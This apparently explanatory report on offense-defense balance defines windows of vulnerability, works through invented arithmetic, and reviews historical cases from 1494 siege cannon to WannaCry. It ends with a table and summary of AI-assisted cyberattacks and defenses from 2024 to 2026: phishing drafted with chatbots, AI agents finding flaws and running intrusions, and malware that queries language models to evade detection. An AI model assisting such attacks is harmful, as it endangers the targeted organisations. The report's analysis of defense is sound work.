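# Offensive and Defensive AI Capabilities: Which Arrives First, and the Windows of Vulnerability Between Them

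## What a window of vulnerability is and how to measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help both attackers and defenders, often through the same capability. An AI model that finds flaws in software is as useful to a criminal looking for a way into a hospital's network as it is to the engineers who want to repair that network first. But the two sides rarely benefit at the same time. A *window of vulnerability* is the time from when attackers can use a new capability until most of their possible targets have a defense against it.

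Such windows are much older than AI. They have opened in war and computer security, and people now worry about them in biosecurity (protection against harmful organisms and toxins, natural or deliberate) and synthetic media (machine-generated images, sound and video). Some close within weeks, while others stay open for years. For a few kinds of attack, nobody knows whether a good defense will ever arrive. We need a few definitions and a little arithmetic to tell these cases apart.

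### The offense-defense balance

The *offense-defense balance* is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The idea comes from the study of war. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. An old rule of thumb is that an invading army must be three times the size of the army it attacks, which would mean that land war favors the defender. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) finds no consensus on the common belief that computer security favors the attacker.

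Lohn also doubts that there is a single balance to measure. People use the phrase to mean the likelihood of conflict, money spent, damage done, the power to coerce a rival or plain inconvenience, and these need not move together. He thinks it is more useful to ask which way a new technology shifts the balance than where the balance stands. His objection is strong against verdicts on a whole field. For one kind of attack on one kind of target, we can still give a sensible answer about whether the attacker or the defender has to spend more, though the figures can be very rough. Lohn mentions estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation that differ by a factor of a million.

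A cost ratio does not measure when defenders will be vulnerable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, expect heavy investment by both sides to favor defenders in ground invasions and some cyberattacks. Such fields can still pass through a dangerous period before defenders have made that investment, and some defenders may never make it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that an attacker who spends something has the advantage over a company that spends nothing on defense, whatever the theory predicts for high spending on both sides.

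A study can measure the balance between offense and defense without measuring timing. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), researchers had *AI agents*, systems that carry out a task over many steps using software tools, attack and defend the same targets simultaneously, with a 15-minute limit. The attacking agents could not reliably complete attacks that needed several stages. The defending agents often found and blocked dangerous inputs faster, but this made the services somewhat less available. These results are evidence about how hard attack and defense are when both sides start together. The experiment deliberately excluded the delays a real company faces, where a fix might wait weeks for testing and approval while the attack continues.

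### Three dates and two lags

Claims that "AI can now do this" often conflate three dates: when a capability first exists anywhere, when attackers can use it, and when the defense is in place.

A dangerous AI capability usually appears first inside a company, in a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Whether the capability matters depends on *uplift*, the increase in what a person can do with AI compared with what the same person can do with other resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to test for uplift, which is to compare people who have the model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, so releasing it does not open a window of vulnerability.

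Attackers often have to wait for access to a new capability. The *access lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance anywhere and its availability to people who would misuse it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts. These controls do much less to prevent misuse once somebody publishes an *open-weight model* of similar ability, because anyone can download such a model's parameters and its maker cannot withdraw access. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reports July 2026 figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the institute's cyber evaluations, the leading open-weight systems performed about as well as closed systems from four to seven months earlier. In tests between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

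Each kind of attacker has its own access lag, and therefore its own window, so it would be a mistake to use "four to seven months" directly as the access lag in a calculation. Commey also distinguishes the two. A well-funded group may get access sooner by stealing a model, training a copy on its outputs or buying access through a middleman. A poorer group may get access later than the release date suggests. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model eleven days after announcing it, but recommends running them on at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that do AI computation, and few petty criminals have that many.

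In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time society has to prepare between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it is widely available. She argues for using that time for defensive work, because any fixed level of AI capability soon becomes cheap.

A defense has its own lag, the *deployment lag*, between its first working version and its use by most of those who need it. *Coverage* is the share of possible targets that the defense protects at a given date. In software the usual defense is a *patch*, a change to a program that removes a flaw. A *zero-day* is a flaw for which no fix exists when attackers can first use it, typically because the program's maker doesn't know about it and so has had zero days to fix it. An *n-day* is a flaw that somebody has already published or fixed, but that remains open wherever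 users have not installed the fix. Linux Today's *Closing the Window of Exposure* quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier's definition of a "window of exposure", which lasts until a patch exists "and that patch is installed."

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) showed how long installing a fix can take. The study used break-in reports collected by the CERT Coordination Center to trace the history of the most frequently reported flaws. One was in phf, a program for looking up names and telephone numbers that came with two widely distributed web servers. Jennifer Myers published the flaw on February 5, 1996, and within weeks several organizations had issued advisories explaining how to correct it. The first known script to automate an attack appeared in June. Reported break-ins rose steeply only in August, and they continued until November 1998.

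Attackers kept getting in for more than two and a half years while a fix was publicly available. Defenders ought to have the advantage against a flaw like this, because someone else has already worked out the correction. Arbaugh and his colleagues concluded that administrators could have prevented almost all of the reported intrusions in their study by keeping systems up to date. Their data came only from victims who chose to report, so the counts cannot represent the whole internet, but the same pattern appeared in the other cases they examined.

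With both lags in hand, the length of a window of vulnerability, W, is a subtraction:

**W = (date the defense works + deployment lag) − (date the capability first exists + access lag)**

The first bracket is the date when most targets have the defense, and the second is the date when attackers can start using the capability. If W is positive, it is the length of the window. If W is negative, most targets had protection before attackers could use the capability.

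Attackers can exploit a zero-day before any defense works, whereas an n-day already has a working defense and the window stays open because of the deployment lag. For some threats, a working defense may never arrive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that still fails to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. In that case W has no end, even if defenders act sooner.

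The formula has two practical difficulties. The date a capability first exists may be unknowable, because a person who discovers a flaw, or a state that builds a tool, can keep it secret. The four quantities can also affect one another. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to work out how to exploit the flaw, according to an article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, so the maker shortens the access lag by releasing the fix.

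### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A new attack capability appears in month 0, and attackers get hold of it in month 6, so the access lag is six months. A defense works in month 1. Its coverage then rises evenly from nothing to 90% over the next 12 months, which is 7.5 percentage points a month, and "most targets" here means 90% of them. The formula gives

W = (1 + 12) − (0 + 6) = 7 months,

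and the window runs from month 6 to month 13.

By the time attackers can start, the defense has been spreading for five months and covers 37.5% of targets. The uncovered share falls in a straight line from 62.5% to 10% in month 13, averaging 36.25%. Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a month, spread at random over all targets, and an attempt succeeds if and only if its target is uncovered. Over seven months they make 70 attempts, of which 36.25%, or about 25, succeed.

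A window's length means little without the coverage level that ends it, which here is 90%. Coverage passes one half late in the eighth month, so reading "most" as "more than half" would give a window of under two months from the same events.

Attacks also continue beyond month 13. If coverage stays at 90%, one attempt in ten still succeeds, or one a month, and in a little over two years these successes equal the number during the window. Attacks can also succeed when W is negative. If the rollout had taken four months instead of twelve, W would have been minus one, but attackers starting in month 6 would still have found a tenth of the targets open.

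### Why length is a poor measure of danger

What people care about is the harm. Expected harm is the attack rate, times the uncovered share, times the damage that each successful attack does, summed over time:

**expected harm = sum over all months of (attempts per month × uncovered share × damage per success)**

W specifies only the start and end of the dangerous period. The table changes one element of the invented example at a time and shows the number of successes inside the window.

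| Invented case | W in months | Successful attacks in the window |
|---|---|---|
| Base example | 7 | about 25 |
| No coverage until month 13, then 90% at once | 7 | 70 |
| Coverage already 80% in month 6, rising evenly to 90% in month 13 | 7 | 10 or 11 |
| Attempts rise evenly from 10 to 40 a month | 7 | about 54 |
| Attackers get access in month 3 | 10 | about 48 |

Four windows of the same length differ almost sevenfold in the number of successful attacks. In the last row, attackers gain three months and W grows by less than half, but successful attacks nearly double because the extra months come at the start, when the defense covers hardly anyone. Delay and early coverage are therefore most valuable at the start of the window. *Differential development* means deliberately advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, or delaying the dangerous ones.

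The row with rising attempts is probably more realistic than the base example. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a flaw that, until it is patched, draws new attackers at a rate that depends on how many are already working on it. The reports from the 1990s also fit a rising rate. In each of their cases, Arbaugh and his colleagues found that intrusions surged after the attack was automated, when a fix had been available for at least a month. The phf window opened in February 1996, but most of its measurable harm came after June.

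Real attackers do not pick targets at random, either, so the uncovered share understates how many attacks will succeed. In the late 1990s, for example, some intruders scanned networks of several million addresses for machines that might be open to a flaw in mail-server software. If attackers could always find an uncovered target, all 70 attempts in the base example would succeed, and 90% coverage would protect only the covered targets without reducing the number of successful attacks. The uncovered share can also err in the other direction, because some attempts on unprotected targets will fail. An attack commonly takes several steps, and as the first key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out, each step is another chance for the defender to notice.

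Damage per success may be the hardest term to estimate. Twenty-five defaced websites are a nuisance, but a single successful biological attack could do more damage than every cyberattack in the table. A short window with one expected biological attack might therefore deserve more attention than a long one with hundreds of expected cyberattacks. Damage can also be greatest among the targets that are protected last, such as hospitals, which are known for slow patching. In that case, an average over all targets would underestimate the damage per success.

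The lags themselves are guesses until afterwards, and Commey's model shows what that uncertainty does to a plan. Suppose a developer gives selected defenders a new model before the public gets it. The head start works only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ the yearly rate at which adversaries obtain a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. If both waiting times are random, with rates that stay constant however long the wait has already lasted, the chance of success is

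**μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4) and the head start is one year, the chance that protection comes first is about 11.0%. Commey's rates are illustrative, and actual rollouts do not proceed at a constant rate. Still, with these values a longer head start would barely help. Even if the developer never released the model to the public, the chance would rise only to 11.1%. Faster deployment would help far more. If defenders also needed three months, they would have nearly an even chance within the same year.

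## Four past windows: siege cannon, U-boats, ballistic missiles and internet worms

Commey models how quickly defenders can deploy a defense that already exists. Such defenses existed for merchant ships off the American coast in 1942 and for Windows computers in the early 2000s. Italian fortress builders in 1494 were worse off because they still had to develop walls that could withstand the new French guns. Nobody has ever had a good defense against a large nuclear missile attack.

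A window can therefore close by *invention*, when someone devises a new defense, or by *deployment*, when defenders put a known defense to use. If neither happens, *deterrence* may still prevent an attack because the attacker expects the harm from retaliation to outweigh any gain, but it gives no protection if the attacker goes ahead anyway.

### Siege cannon in Italy, 1494

European castles had high walls because attackers usually tried to climb over them with ladders or siege towers. With a fixed amount of stone, a higher wall has to be thinner. Devereaux (2021), in *Collections*, a series on the history of fortification, argues that high, thin walls made sense for centuries. Even the trebuchet, a large catapult driven by a falling weight, usually smashed battlements and towers rather than opening a hole in the wall. Builders responded by making castle walls only about half a meter thicker.

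Guns reached Europe around 1300, and armies were using them in sieges by the 1330s, but makers needed another century to produce barrels big and strong enough to destroy a major fortification. In 1453 the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II fired some 5,000 shots at the walls of Constantinople and took the city. Italian rulers had about forty years' notice that heavy guns could defeat the most famous walls in the Christian world.

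Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494 with mobile guns. They had longer barrels, wheeled carriages and side pivots that made them easier to aim up and down. The University of Oxford's *French invasion of Italy, 1494* quotes the Italian historian Francesco Guicciardini, who wrote that horses drew these bronze guns as fast as the army marched. He also claimed that the guns did in hours what had previously taken as many days.

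Charles reached the fortress of Mordano, in Romagna, on October 19, 1494. Its defenders might have expected to delay him for weeks or months. The French guns opened a breach, and on October 20 his troops sacked the fortress and massacred its inhabitants. Florence promptly surrendered, and by February 1495 Charles controlled the kingdom of Naples.

One part of the defense, the angle bastion, already existed. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, dates its invention to seven years before the invasion. The full design took longer because it had to withstand cannon fire and also keep soldiers from climbing the walls. Earth absorbs a cannonball that would crack masonry, so the new walls were thick banks of earth faced with stone or brick. But a bank of earth has to be wide at the bottom, so the same labor builds a much lower wall than a castle's, and soldiers can climb it more easily.

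The bastion, a pointed platform that juts out from the wall, solved the climbing problem. The many muskets and small cannon on its sides can fire along the foot of the wall at anyone who reaches it. Heavier guns on the outward faces fire back at the besiegers' artillery, and incoming balls tend to glance off those faces because they stand at an angle to the enemy. A wide ditch slows the attackers and makes the wall effectively taller. Engineers had to work out the angles carefully, since attackers could get in at any stretch of wall that no gun could cover. Chinese cities already had some of this protection by accident, because their builders had long used cores of packed earth, which made the walls very thick at the base.

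Italian engineers began by hastily adapting the old walls. The first mature bastion forts appeared in the early 1500s, and the design then spread through much of Europe. Individual aristocrats could not afford such a fort or the large garrison it required, and even states struggled to pay for the warfare of the period. The Spanish crown went bankrupt eight times between 1557 and 1653, mainly because of military spending, though fortresses were only part of that spending.

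We have no good count of the share of European towns with modern walls in any given year, so we have to judge the length of the window from what happened in war. Devereaux describes the wars from about 1450 to 1550 as remarkably decisive and those of the following century as bloody, expensive and inconclusive, and he gives the new forts some of the credit for the change. On that reading, the window lasted up to a century in Europe as a whole and perhaps a few decades in Italy, where the new forts first appeared. Later sieges were slower. The siege of Breda in 1624 took nine months, fairly short for the time, and the siege of Ostend, which began in 1601, took three years. Effective explosive shells eventually helped attackers overcome the new forts, but the first shrapnel shell dates from 1784, and gunners needed longer still to make shells burst at the right moment.

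Historians disagree about how much the cannon contributed to the French success. According to *The Romagna campaign of 1494*, a study of the campaign that ended at Mordano, contemporaries and modern scholars have pointed to the poor state of Italian armies or the disunity of the Italian states. The account in Weapons and Warfare compares the invasion to a blitzkrieg and argues that speed and energy mattered as much as physical destruction. The French rarely had to set up their guns, because most fortresses surrendered as the army approached.

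A garrison that surrendered because it expected cannon to breach its walls was still defeated by cannon, so such surrenders are weaker evidence against the importance of cannon than they seem. Even so, cannon probably explain the fall of Mordano better than the fall of Italy as a whole. Pisa is a better counterexample. It declared independence from Florence in 1494 and spent much of the next fifteen years under siege, according to a Weapons and Warfare article on the later Italian wars. If cannon had made every existing city wall useless, Florence should have retaken Pisa quickly. Charles also failed to keep what he had won. An alliance of Italian and foreign powers formed against him in 1495 and fought him to a bloody draw at Fornovo that July.

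### U-boats off the American coast, January to August 1942

German submarines, or U-boats, gained an advantage off North America by finding undefended targets, without needing a new weapon. By late 1941 attacks on escorted ships in the Atlantic had become much less successful. In the December battle around Convoy HG 76, the Germans lost four U-boats and sank only two merchant ships. The United States then entered the war, and ships along its coast were sailing alone. The first sinking in the western Atlantic came on January 12, 1942.

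The defense, the convoy, was at least 25 years old. In a *convoy*, merchant ships sail together with warships to protect them, and the Allies had used convoys in 1917 to reduce their losses to German submarines. The US Navy was escorting convoys even before the country entered the war. Michael D. Hull writes for Warfare History Network that a U-boat torpedoed the American destroyer *Kearny* in October 1941 while the ship was escorting one in the Atlantic.

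*Heavy Sinkings on East Coast of United States*, a chapter of an American analysis of the submarine war, attributes the delay to a shortage of escorts. The navy had commitments in the Pacific and on the transatlantic routes, and the country had transferred destroyers to Britain in 1940. Commanders instead tried to protect the long coastal route with patrols, which attacked some U-boats but did not prevent very heavy losses. WW2 Days' *U-Boats Unleashed on East Coast Shipping*, a popular history, blames astonishing negligence by the navy's leaders, above all Admiral Ernest King.

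Both explanations may be partly right. The ships were scarce, but some of the escorts that made coastal convoys possible in May came from reorganizing existing forces. The American, British and Canadian navies pooled their transatlantic escorts, which released a few destroyers. Britain also sent 24 armed trawlers and handed over ten corvettes, which are small escort ships. Presumably at least some of this could have happened earlier.

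Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, knew that his opportunity would not last. The maritime archaeologist Joe Hoyt quotes Dönitz's advice to exploit it with all available forces "before the anticipated changes occurred." An attacker who expects a window to close has a reason to attack as much as possible at the start.

In April 1942, U-boats sank 24 ships in the Eastern Sea Frontier, the naval command responsible for most of the American Atlantic coast. Those ships totaled 138,121 tons, according to the frontier's *War Diary April 1942* (1942), and made up a third of all the ships that submarines sank worldwide that month. Convoys between Norfolk, Virginia, and Key West, Florida, began on May 14, about four months after the first sinking. Losses in the frontier fell to 23,000 tons for the whole month. In August, U-boats made no attacks in the coastal waters from Nova Scotia to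 the tip of Florida.

Convoys cannot explain all of the fall in May, since they ran for only the second half of the month. Some of the U-boats had also moved to easier hunting grounds. The Germans sank 41 ships around the Gulf of Mexico in May, a record for any area, with an average of only about four U-boats at sea there. Protecting one coast did little for ships that still sailed alone elsewhere, and worldwide losses to submarines kept rising to their wartime peak of 141 ships in June.

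In July the navy extended convoys to most coastal shipping, including routes through the Caribbean and the Gulf. The navy's analysis compares the months before and after that extension across the whole US Strategic Area, the large part of the western Atlantic in which the United States directed the defense:

| US Strategic Area, 1942 | January to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Ships at sea | about 600 | about 600 |
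| Share of ships in convoy | 40% | 80% |
| U-boats at sea | about 30 | about 50 |
| Independent ships lost per month | 20% | 33% |
| Convoyed ships lost per month | 4% | 6% |
| Ships sunk per U-boat per month | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| U-boats lost per month | about 1.3 | about 4.3 |

In both periods, a ship sailing alone was about five times as likely to be lost as a ship in convoy. Sailing became more dangerous for both groups after July, because there were more U-boats, but total losses fell from about 82 ships a month to about 69 because twice as many ships sailed in convoy. If the share in convoy had stayed at 40% and the later loss rates had still applied, losses would have been about 133 ships a month. This estimate is rough, because the loss rates would have changed with the number of unescorted targets.

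Losses during the window were heavy. U-boats sank an average of 71 ships a month in the US Strategic Area from January to September, or about 640 in all. WW2 Days gives a narrower total of 397 ships sunk along the North American coast in six months, with nearly 5,000 deaths, but it is a popular site and not a strong source for a death toll.

On July 19, Dönitz called off the offensive against the East Coast. According to HistoryNet, both he and the American command credited the coastal convoys with ending it. Air patrols also helped. American planes flew about 5,000 hours over the Eastern Sea Frontier in January and about 25,000 in July. In the Caribbean, heavy losses continued through August, even among ships in convoy. U-boats sank 14 of these ships that month around the Windward Passage, between Cuba and Haiti. Many U-boats then returned to the mid-Atlantic, where convoys sailed beyond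 the range of land-based aircraft.

This window closed through deployment, without any new invention. The whole delay between January and May came from finding escorts and organizing the ships to sail with them.

### Ballistic missiles and the American debate of 1979 to 1983

An intercontinental ballistic missile can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles with several warheads that could each strike a different target. This made defense even harder, because an attacker could add warheads to existing missiles, while the defender would need to stop each warhead separately. The United States operated a system for shooting down missiles only briefly, in 1975 and 1976.

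The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), led by Brent Scowcroft, concluded that current technology offered "no real promise" of defending the United States against a massive nuclear attack in the twentieth century. For this threat, the formula for W has no date for a working defense. States relied instead on deterrence, with each side keeping enough weapons that some would survive any attack and could destroy much of the attacker's country.

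The "window of vulnerability" debate concerned a narrower fear, that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy the American weapons meant for retaliation. As Time's *Closing a Window, Slowly* summarizes it, Soviet missiles were becoming so numerous and accurate that American land-based missiles would soon be open to a first strike. The American missiles sat in *silos*, reinforced underground launchers at fixed, known positions.

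*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes the late-1970s argument. Analysts often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. American submarines and bombers would survive, but most of their weapons were unsuitable for attacking Soviet silos. If the president used them against Soviet cities, the remaining Soviet missiles could destroy American cities. The president might therefore do nothing, and the Soviet Union might use that prospect to get its way in a crisis. The window was supposed to open in the early 1980s and close in the mid-to-late 1980s, when new American missiles would be ready.

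Henry Kissinger is an example of how opinion changed. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), he publicly dismissed superiority in strategic nuclear weapons as meaningless in 1974, when he was Secretary of State. By 1979 he thought American superiority had been valuable and was concerned about the coming Soviet superiority. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* reports his forecast of five to seven dangerous years, but objects that no one could cite a Soviet authority to support the whole idea.

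The Scowcroft Commission thought that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 silos. But it argued that an attacker would also have to deal with the American bombers, and could not catch both by surprise.

This is because missiles from Soviet submarines near the coast could reach the bomber bases much sooner than ICBMs could reach the silos. If the Soviet Union launched both at the same time, warheads would hit the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before any hit the silos, and the United States could fire its ICBMs in that interval. If the submarines waited so that all the warheads arrived together, the bombers would have time to take off after the first ICBM launch. American submarines at sea would survive in either case.

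The commission still recommended putting 100 MX missiles, each with many warheads, into existing silos, and designing a small single-warhead missile that would be a less attractive target. It also recommended arms control agreements that would encourage both sides to rely less on large missiles. President Ronald Reagan endorsed the report on April 19, 1983.

The New Leader's *The Politics of Saving the MX* called the report "a shrewdly crafted political package" for getting the MX approved. The plan was odd because the MX had begun as a way to escape the vulnerability of the silos, and now it was going into those same silos. The commission had other reasons for buying the missile, such as being able to attack Soviet silos and having something to bargain with, but these did not make American silos any harder to destroy.

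Twenty-five years later, Podvig compared the American estimates with Soviet documents in an archive at Stanford University. The crucial number was accuracy, which engineers measure by *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads land. American intelligence estimated the CEP of the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s at 220 to 280 meters. In Soviet flight tests and planning figures, it was roughly 350 to 400 meters.

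That difference matters a great deal against a silo. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within a distance r. A standard approximation of its chance of doing so is

**1 − 0.5^((r / CEP)²)**

Suppose r is 300 meters, a value invented for this example. With a CEP of 250 meters, one warhead has a 63% chance of destroying the silo, and two independent warheads have an 86% chance. With a CEP of 400 meters, those chances fall to 32% and 54%. If the CEP was believed to be 250 meters but was really 400, a two-warhead attack expected to leave one silo in seven would leave almost half of them, even if every missile worked perfectly.

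Podvig calculated that the Soviet Union did not reach the capability American intelligence had credited it with in the early 1980s until 1991, and then only barely. He also found that many Soviet silos were much weaker than American analysts believed, and that Soviet programs had concentrated on surviving an attack and striking back. He concluded that the window never existed. His accuracy figures come from test flights of about 6,300 kilometers. A wartime attack would have covered 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers, which would probably have made the missiles less accurate.

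Soviet planners had similar fears about the United States. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes interviews in which former officials recalled how they had interpreted satellite pictures of American silos. The silos looked poorly protected and stood close together, so the high command concluded that their missiles were meant for a first strike.

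The predicted window led to no deaths, but it did influence spending. The commission put the cost of its own missile program at $19.9 billion over five years, in 1982 dollars, though some of that would have gone to replacing old missiles anyway. The debate died down after the commission's report, while the wider vulnerability to nuclear missiles remained. Deterrence may explain why there was no nuclear war, but luck or a lack of any wish to attack could also explain it.

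### Internet worms, 2001 to 2017

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Each infected computer searches for others to infect, so reaching another thousand computers takes the attacker almost no extra work, while each computer's owner has to protect it separately.

The six worms below all spread through flaws in Microsoft software. In every case Microsoft had published a patch before the worm appeared:

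| Worm | Patch published | Worm appeared | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | June 18, 2001 | July 12 or 13, 2001 | 24 or 25 |
| Slammer | July 24, 2002 | January 25, 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | July 16, 2003 | August 11, 2003 | 26 |
| Sasser | April 13, 2004 | April 30, 2004 | 17 |
| Conficker | October 23, 2008 | November 20 or 21, 2008 | 28 or 29 |
| WannaCry | March 14, 2017 | May 12, 2017 | 59 |

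The Code Red interval starts with Microsoft's (2001) security bulletin, but some accounts date the patch to June 26, which would shorten the interval to 16 or 17 days. The first version of the worm also had a fault in how it searched for victims. Caseres's *Internet Worms* explains that a corrected version followed six days later, about 31 days after the bulletin.

These intervals measure how long defenders had to install the patch before the worm arrived, not how long the windows lasted. The windows were still open after the worm arrived, and some had opened before the patch was released. Attackers exploited the Conficker flaw in a small number of targeted attacks before Microsoft fixed it. The US National Security Agency had a working tool for exploiting the WannaCry flaw before there was a patch, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published that tool in April 2017, four weeks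 before the worm appeared.

Slammer had the longest interval in the table, but administrators were still not ready. The worm exploited a flaw in SQL Server, a Microsoft database program, and Microsoft (2002) had told administrators to install the patch immediately. In October Microsoft released another patch that combined this fix with others, and on January 17, 2003, it released a full update that also included the fix. The worm arrived eight days later. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *SQL Slammer Hits Web Hard* (2003), some infected servers each sent out more than 50 megabits of traffic per second. Internet providers limited the spread and protected computers whose owners had done nothing by blocking port 1434, the numbered channel through which the worm entered.

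Cleaning up after the Code Red worms reportedly cost $2.6 billion. Blaster infected as many as 10 million computers, according to eWeek's *Worms Exploit Plug and Play Vulnerabilities* (2005).

Windows XP already had a *firewall*, a program that allows or blocks network connections, but most users had to turn it on themselves. In August 2004, Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a large free update that turned the firewall on by default. The computer then refused most connections it had not initiated, so a worm like Blaster or Sasser could no longer reach the faulty program, even if the owner had never installed the patch. The firewall also protected against flaws that nobody had discovered yet, provided that an attack on them needed an incoming connection.

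The update also strongly encouraged users to turn on automatic updates, which reduced the deployment lag. Before, a home user had to learn that a patch existed, find it and install it. With automatic updates, Windows did this itself. Firewalls and patches had existed for years, and the main change was that people got them without having to act.

On August 9, 2005, Microsoft published a patch for a Windows flaw, and according to eWeek, an attack tool appeared a day later. Worms disrupted networks across the United States the following week. Defenders had far less time than with Blaster, but the worms mainly infected computers running the older Windows 2000, because newer protections in Windows XP with Service Pack 2 made the flaw much harder to attack from outside.

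*SQL Slammer 16 years later*, a column by a security writer, credits better monitoring and automatic patching for the end of the fast worms of the early 2000s. Its best evidence, that no other Slammer had appeared, is suggestive, but attackers had also changed. Criminals increasingly wanted to profit from infected computers, and a worm that cripples the whole internet attracts attention but brings in little money. Conficker also still infected millions of computers after 2008. Besides the software flaw it first exploited, it spread through USB drives and weak passwords, and a firewall does little against either.

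WannaCry, which encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom, spread in 2017 because the new defaults had left gaps in organizations. It traveled through Windows file sharing, which companies and hospitals often allow between their own machines. Once it infected one computer, a firewall at the edge of the network could not stop it from reaching the others. Many organizations also controlled their own updates, since a bad patch can break important software.

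dfarq, in *Why the WannaCry outbreak was so bad*, describes this from the point of view of someone who used to install patches for a living. On a schedule that dfarq calls grueling, installation took around 21 days on average, and it was not uncommon elsewhere to be two months behind. WannaCry appeared 59 days after its patch. Some computers could not have been up to date at all, because Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014 and had not offered the patch to the general public for it.

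The outbreak slowed partly because the attackers made a mistake. Adaptive Security's *WannaCry Ransomware Worm* recounts how the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address he had found in the worm, hoping at least to collect statistics. The worm checked that address before encrypting anything and shut down if it got an answer, so registering it stopped most new infections from doing harm. Microsoft also released a patch for Windows XP after the attack had begun. Patching eventually protected most computers, but Hutchins's lucky discovery probably did more to limit the damage in the first days.

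### How much four cases can tell us

The four cases are famous because the attack, or the fear of it, was spectacular. A defense that is in place before attackers arrive leaves much less of a record. In AskWoody's *How long has it been since we had a patched 0day*, a Windows columnist describes challenging readers to name a single patch that led to widespread malicious software within a few weeks. The best-researched reply listed WannaCry, Blaster and Sasser. Microsoft published hundreds of patches in those years, so a table of famous worms cannot show how often a flaw leads to a disaster. Four chosen cases also cannot show whether attackers or defenders usually benefit first from a new technology.

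These cases do rule out the simple claim that a known defense is enough to stop an attack. A known defense did not by itself stop the U-boats or Slammer, and the same was true of the phf flaw in the 1990s. The missile debate shows that estimates of an attacker's capability need caution. An error of about 150 meters in a missile's assumed accuracy was enough to make a limited threat look nearly complete, and contemporaries could not check the figure against Soviet archives.

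The cases also show why a remedy for one window may be useless for another. Deterrence depends on knowing who attacked and being able to threaten something the attacker values. It could work between two governments whose missiles could be traced to their launch sites, but the anonymous author of a worm has much less to fear. More escorts would have helped in January 1942 because the navy already knew how to use them, whereas the garrison of Mordano needed a different kind of wall.

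## Who used AI first in cyberattack and cyberdefense, 2024 to 2026

Early worm writers had to know how to program, and so did the engineers who wrote the patches. Attackers and defenders can now give some of that work to a *large language model*, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text and can write and analyze prose and code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Which side used them first depends on the task.

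The table below gives each side's earliest well-documented use of AI for five tasks. An *exploit* is code or a series of steps that takes advantage of a flaw, for instance to get into a computer. Defenders also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real, and hire *penetration testers* to break into their own networks and report the weaknesses. Attackers don't need to detect intrusions, so the last row gives their first use of AI to avoid detection instead.

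| Task | Defenders | Attackers | First on the public record | Evidence for that order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving people, or stopping deception | Spam filters that learn from examples, late 1990s | Chatbots that help write phishing messages, February 2024 | Defenders with machine learning in general, attackers with language models | Good |
| Finding flaws | Google's Big Sleep, November 2024 | GTG-1002, September 2025; a zero-day in a popular program, May 2026 | Defenders, by 10 to 18 months | Fairly good |
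| Writing exploits | XBOW, June 2025 | GTG-1002, September 2025 | Defenders, by about 3 months | Weak |
| Running intrusions | Penetration tests, which usually stay private | GTG-1002, September 2025 | Attackers | Weak |
| Detecting intrusions, or avoiding detection | Detectors that learn from examples, in research by 1999 | Malware that queries language models, 2025 | Defenders, by many years | Strong |

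### Deceiving people

In *machine learning*, a program works out its rules from examples. Email filters have done this since the late 1990s, learning to recognize junk from messages that people have marked as junk. The same method helps against *phishing*, messages that trick people into giving away a password or running a harmful program.

Attackers were also quick to use chatbots. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as drafting phishing messages, translating documents and correcting scripts. The companies closed the accounts and described the benefit to the attackers as limited. That June, Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI described adversaries who were "at least mildly better" because of AI, according to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’* (2024).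 She thought AI could help a beginner reach an intermediate level. Officials at the same event still believed that AI gave defenders the advantage.

An Iranian group used Google's Gemini model in 2025 to write phishing messages, often posing as people from well-known think tanks, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*. A North Korean group used Gemini to write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. In 2026, suspected North Korean attackers approached cryptocurrency companies through fake recruiters. Investigators could tell that the recruiters' photographs were artificial because they contained SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google's image generators add, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*.

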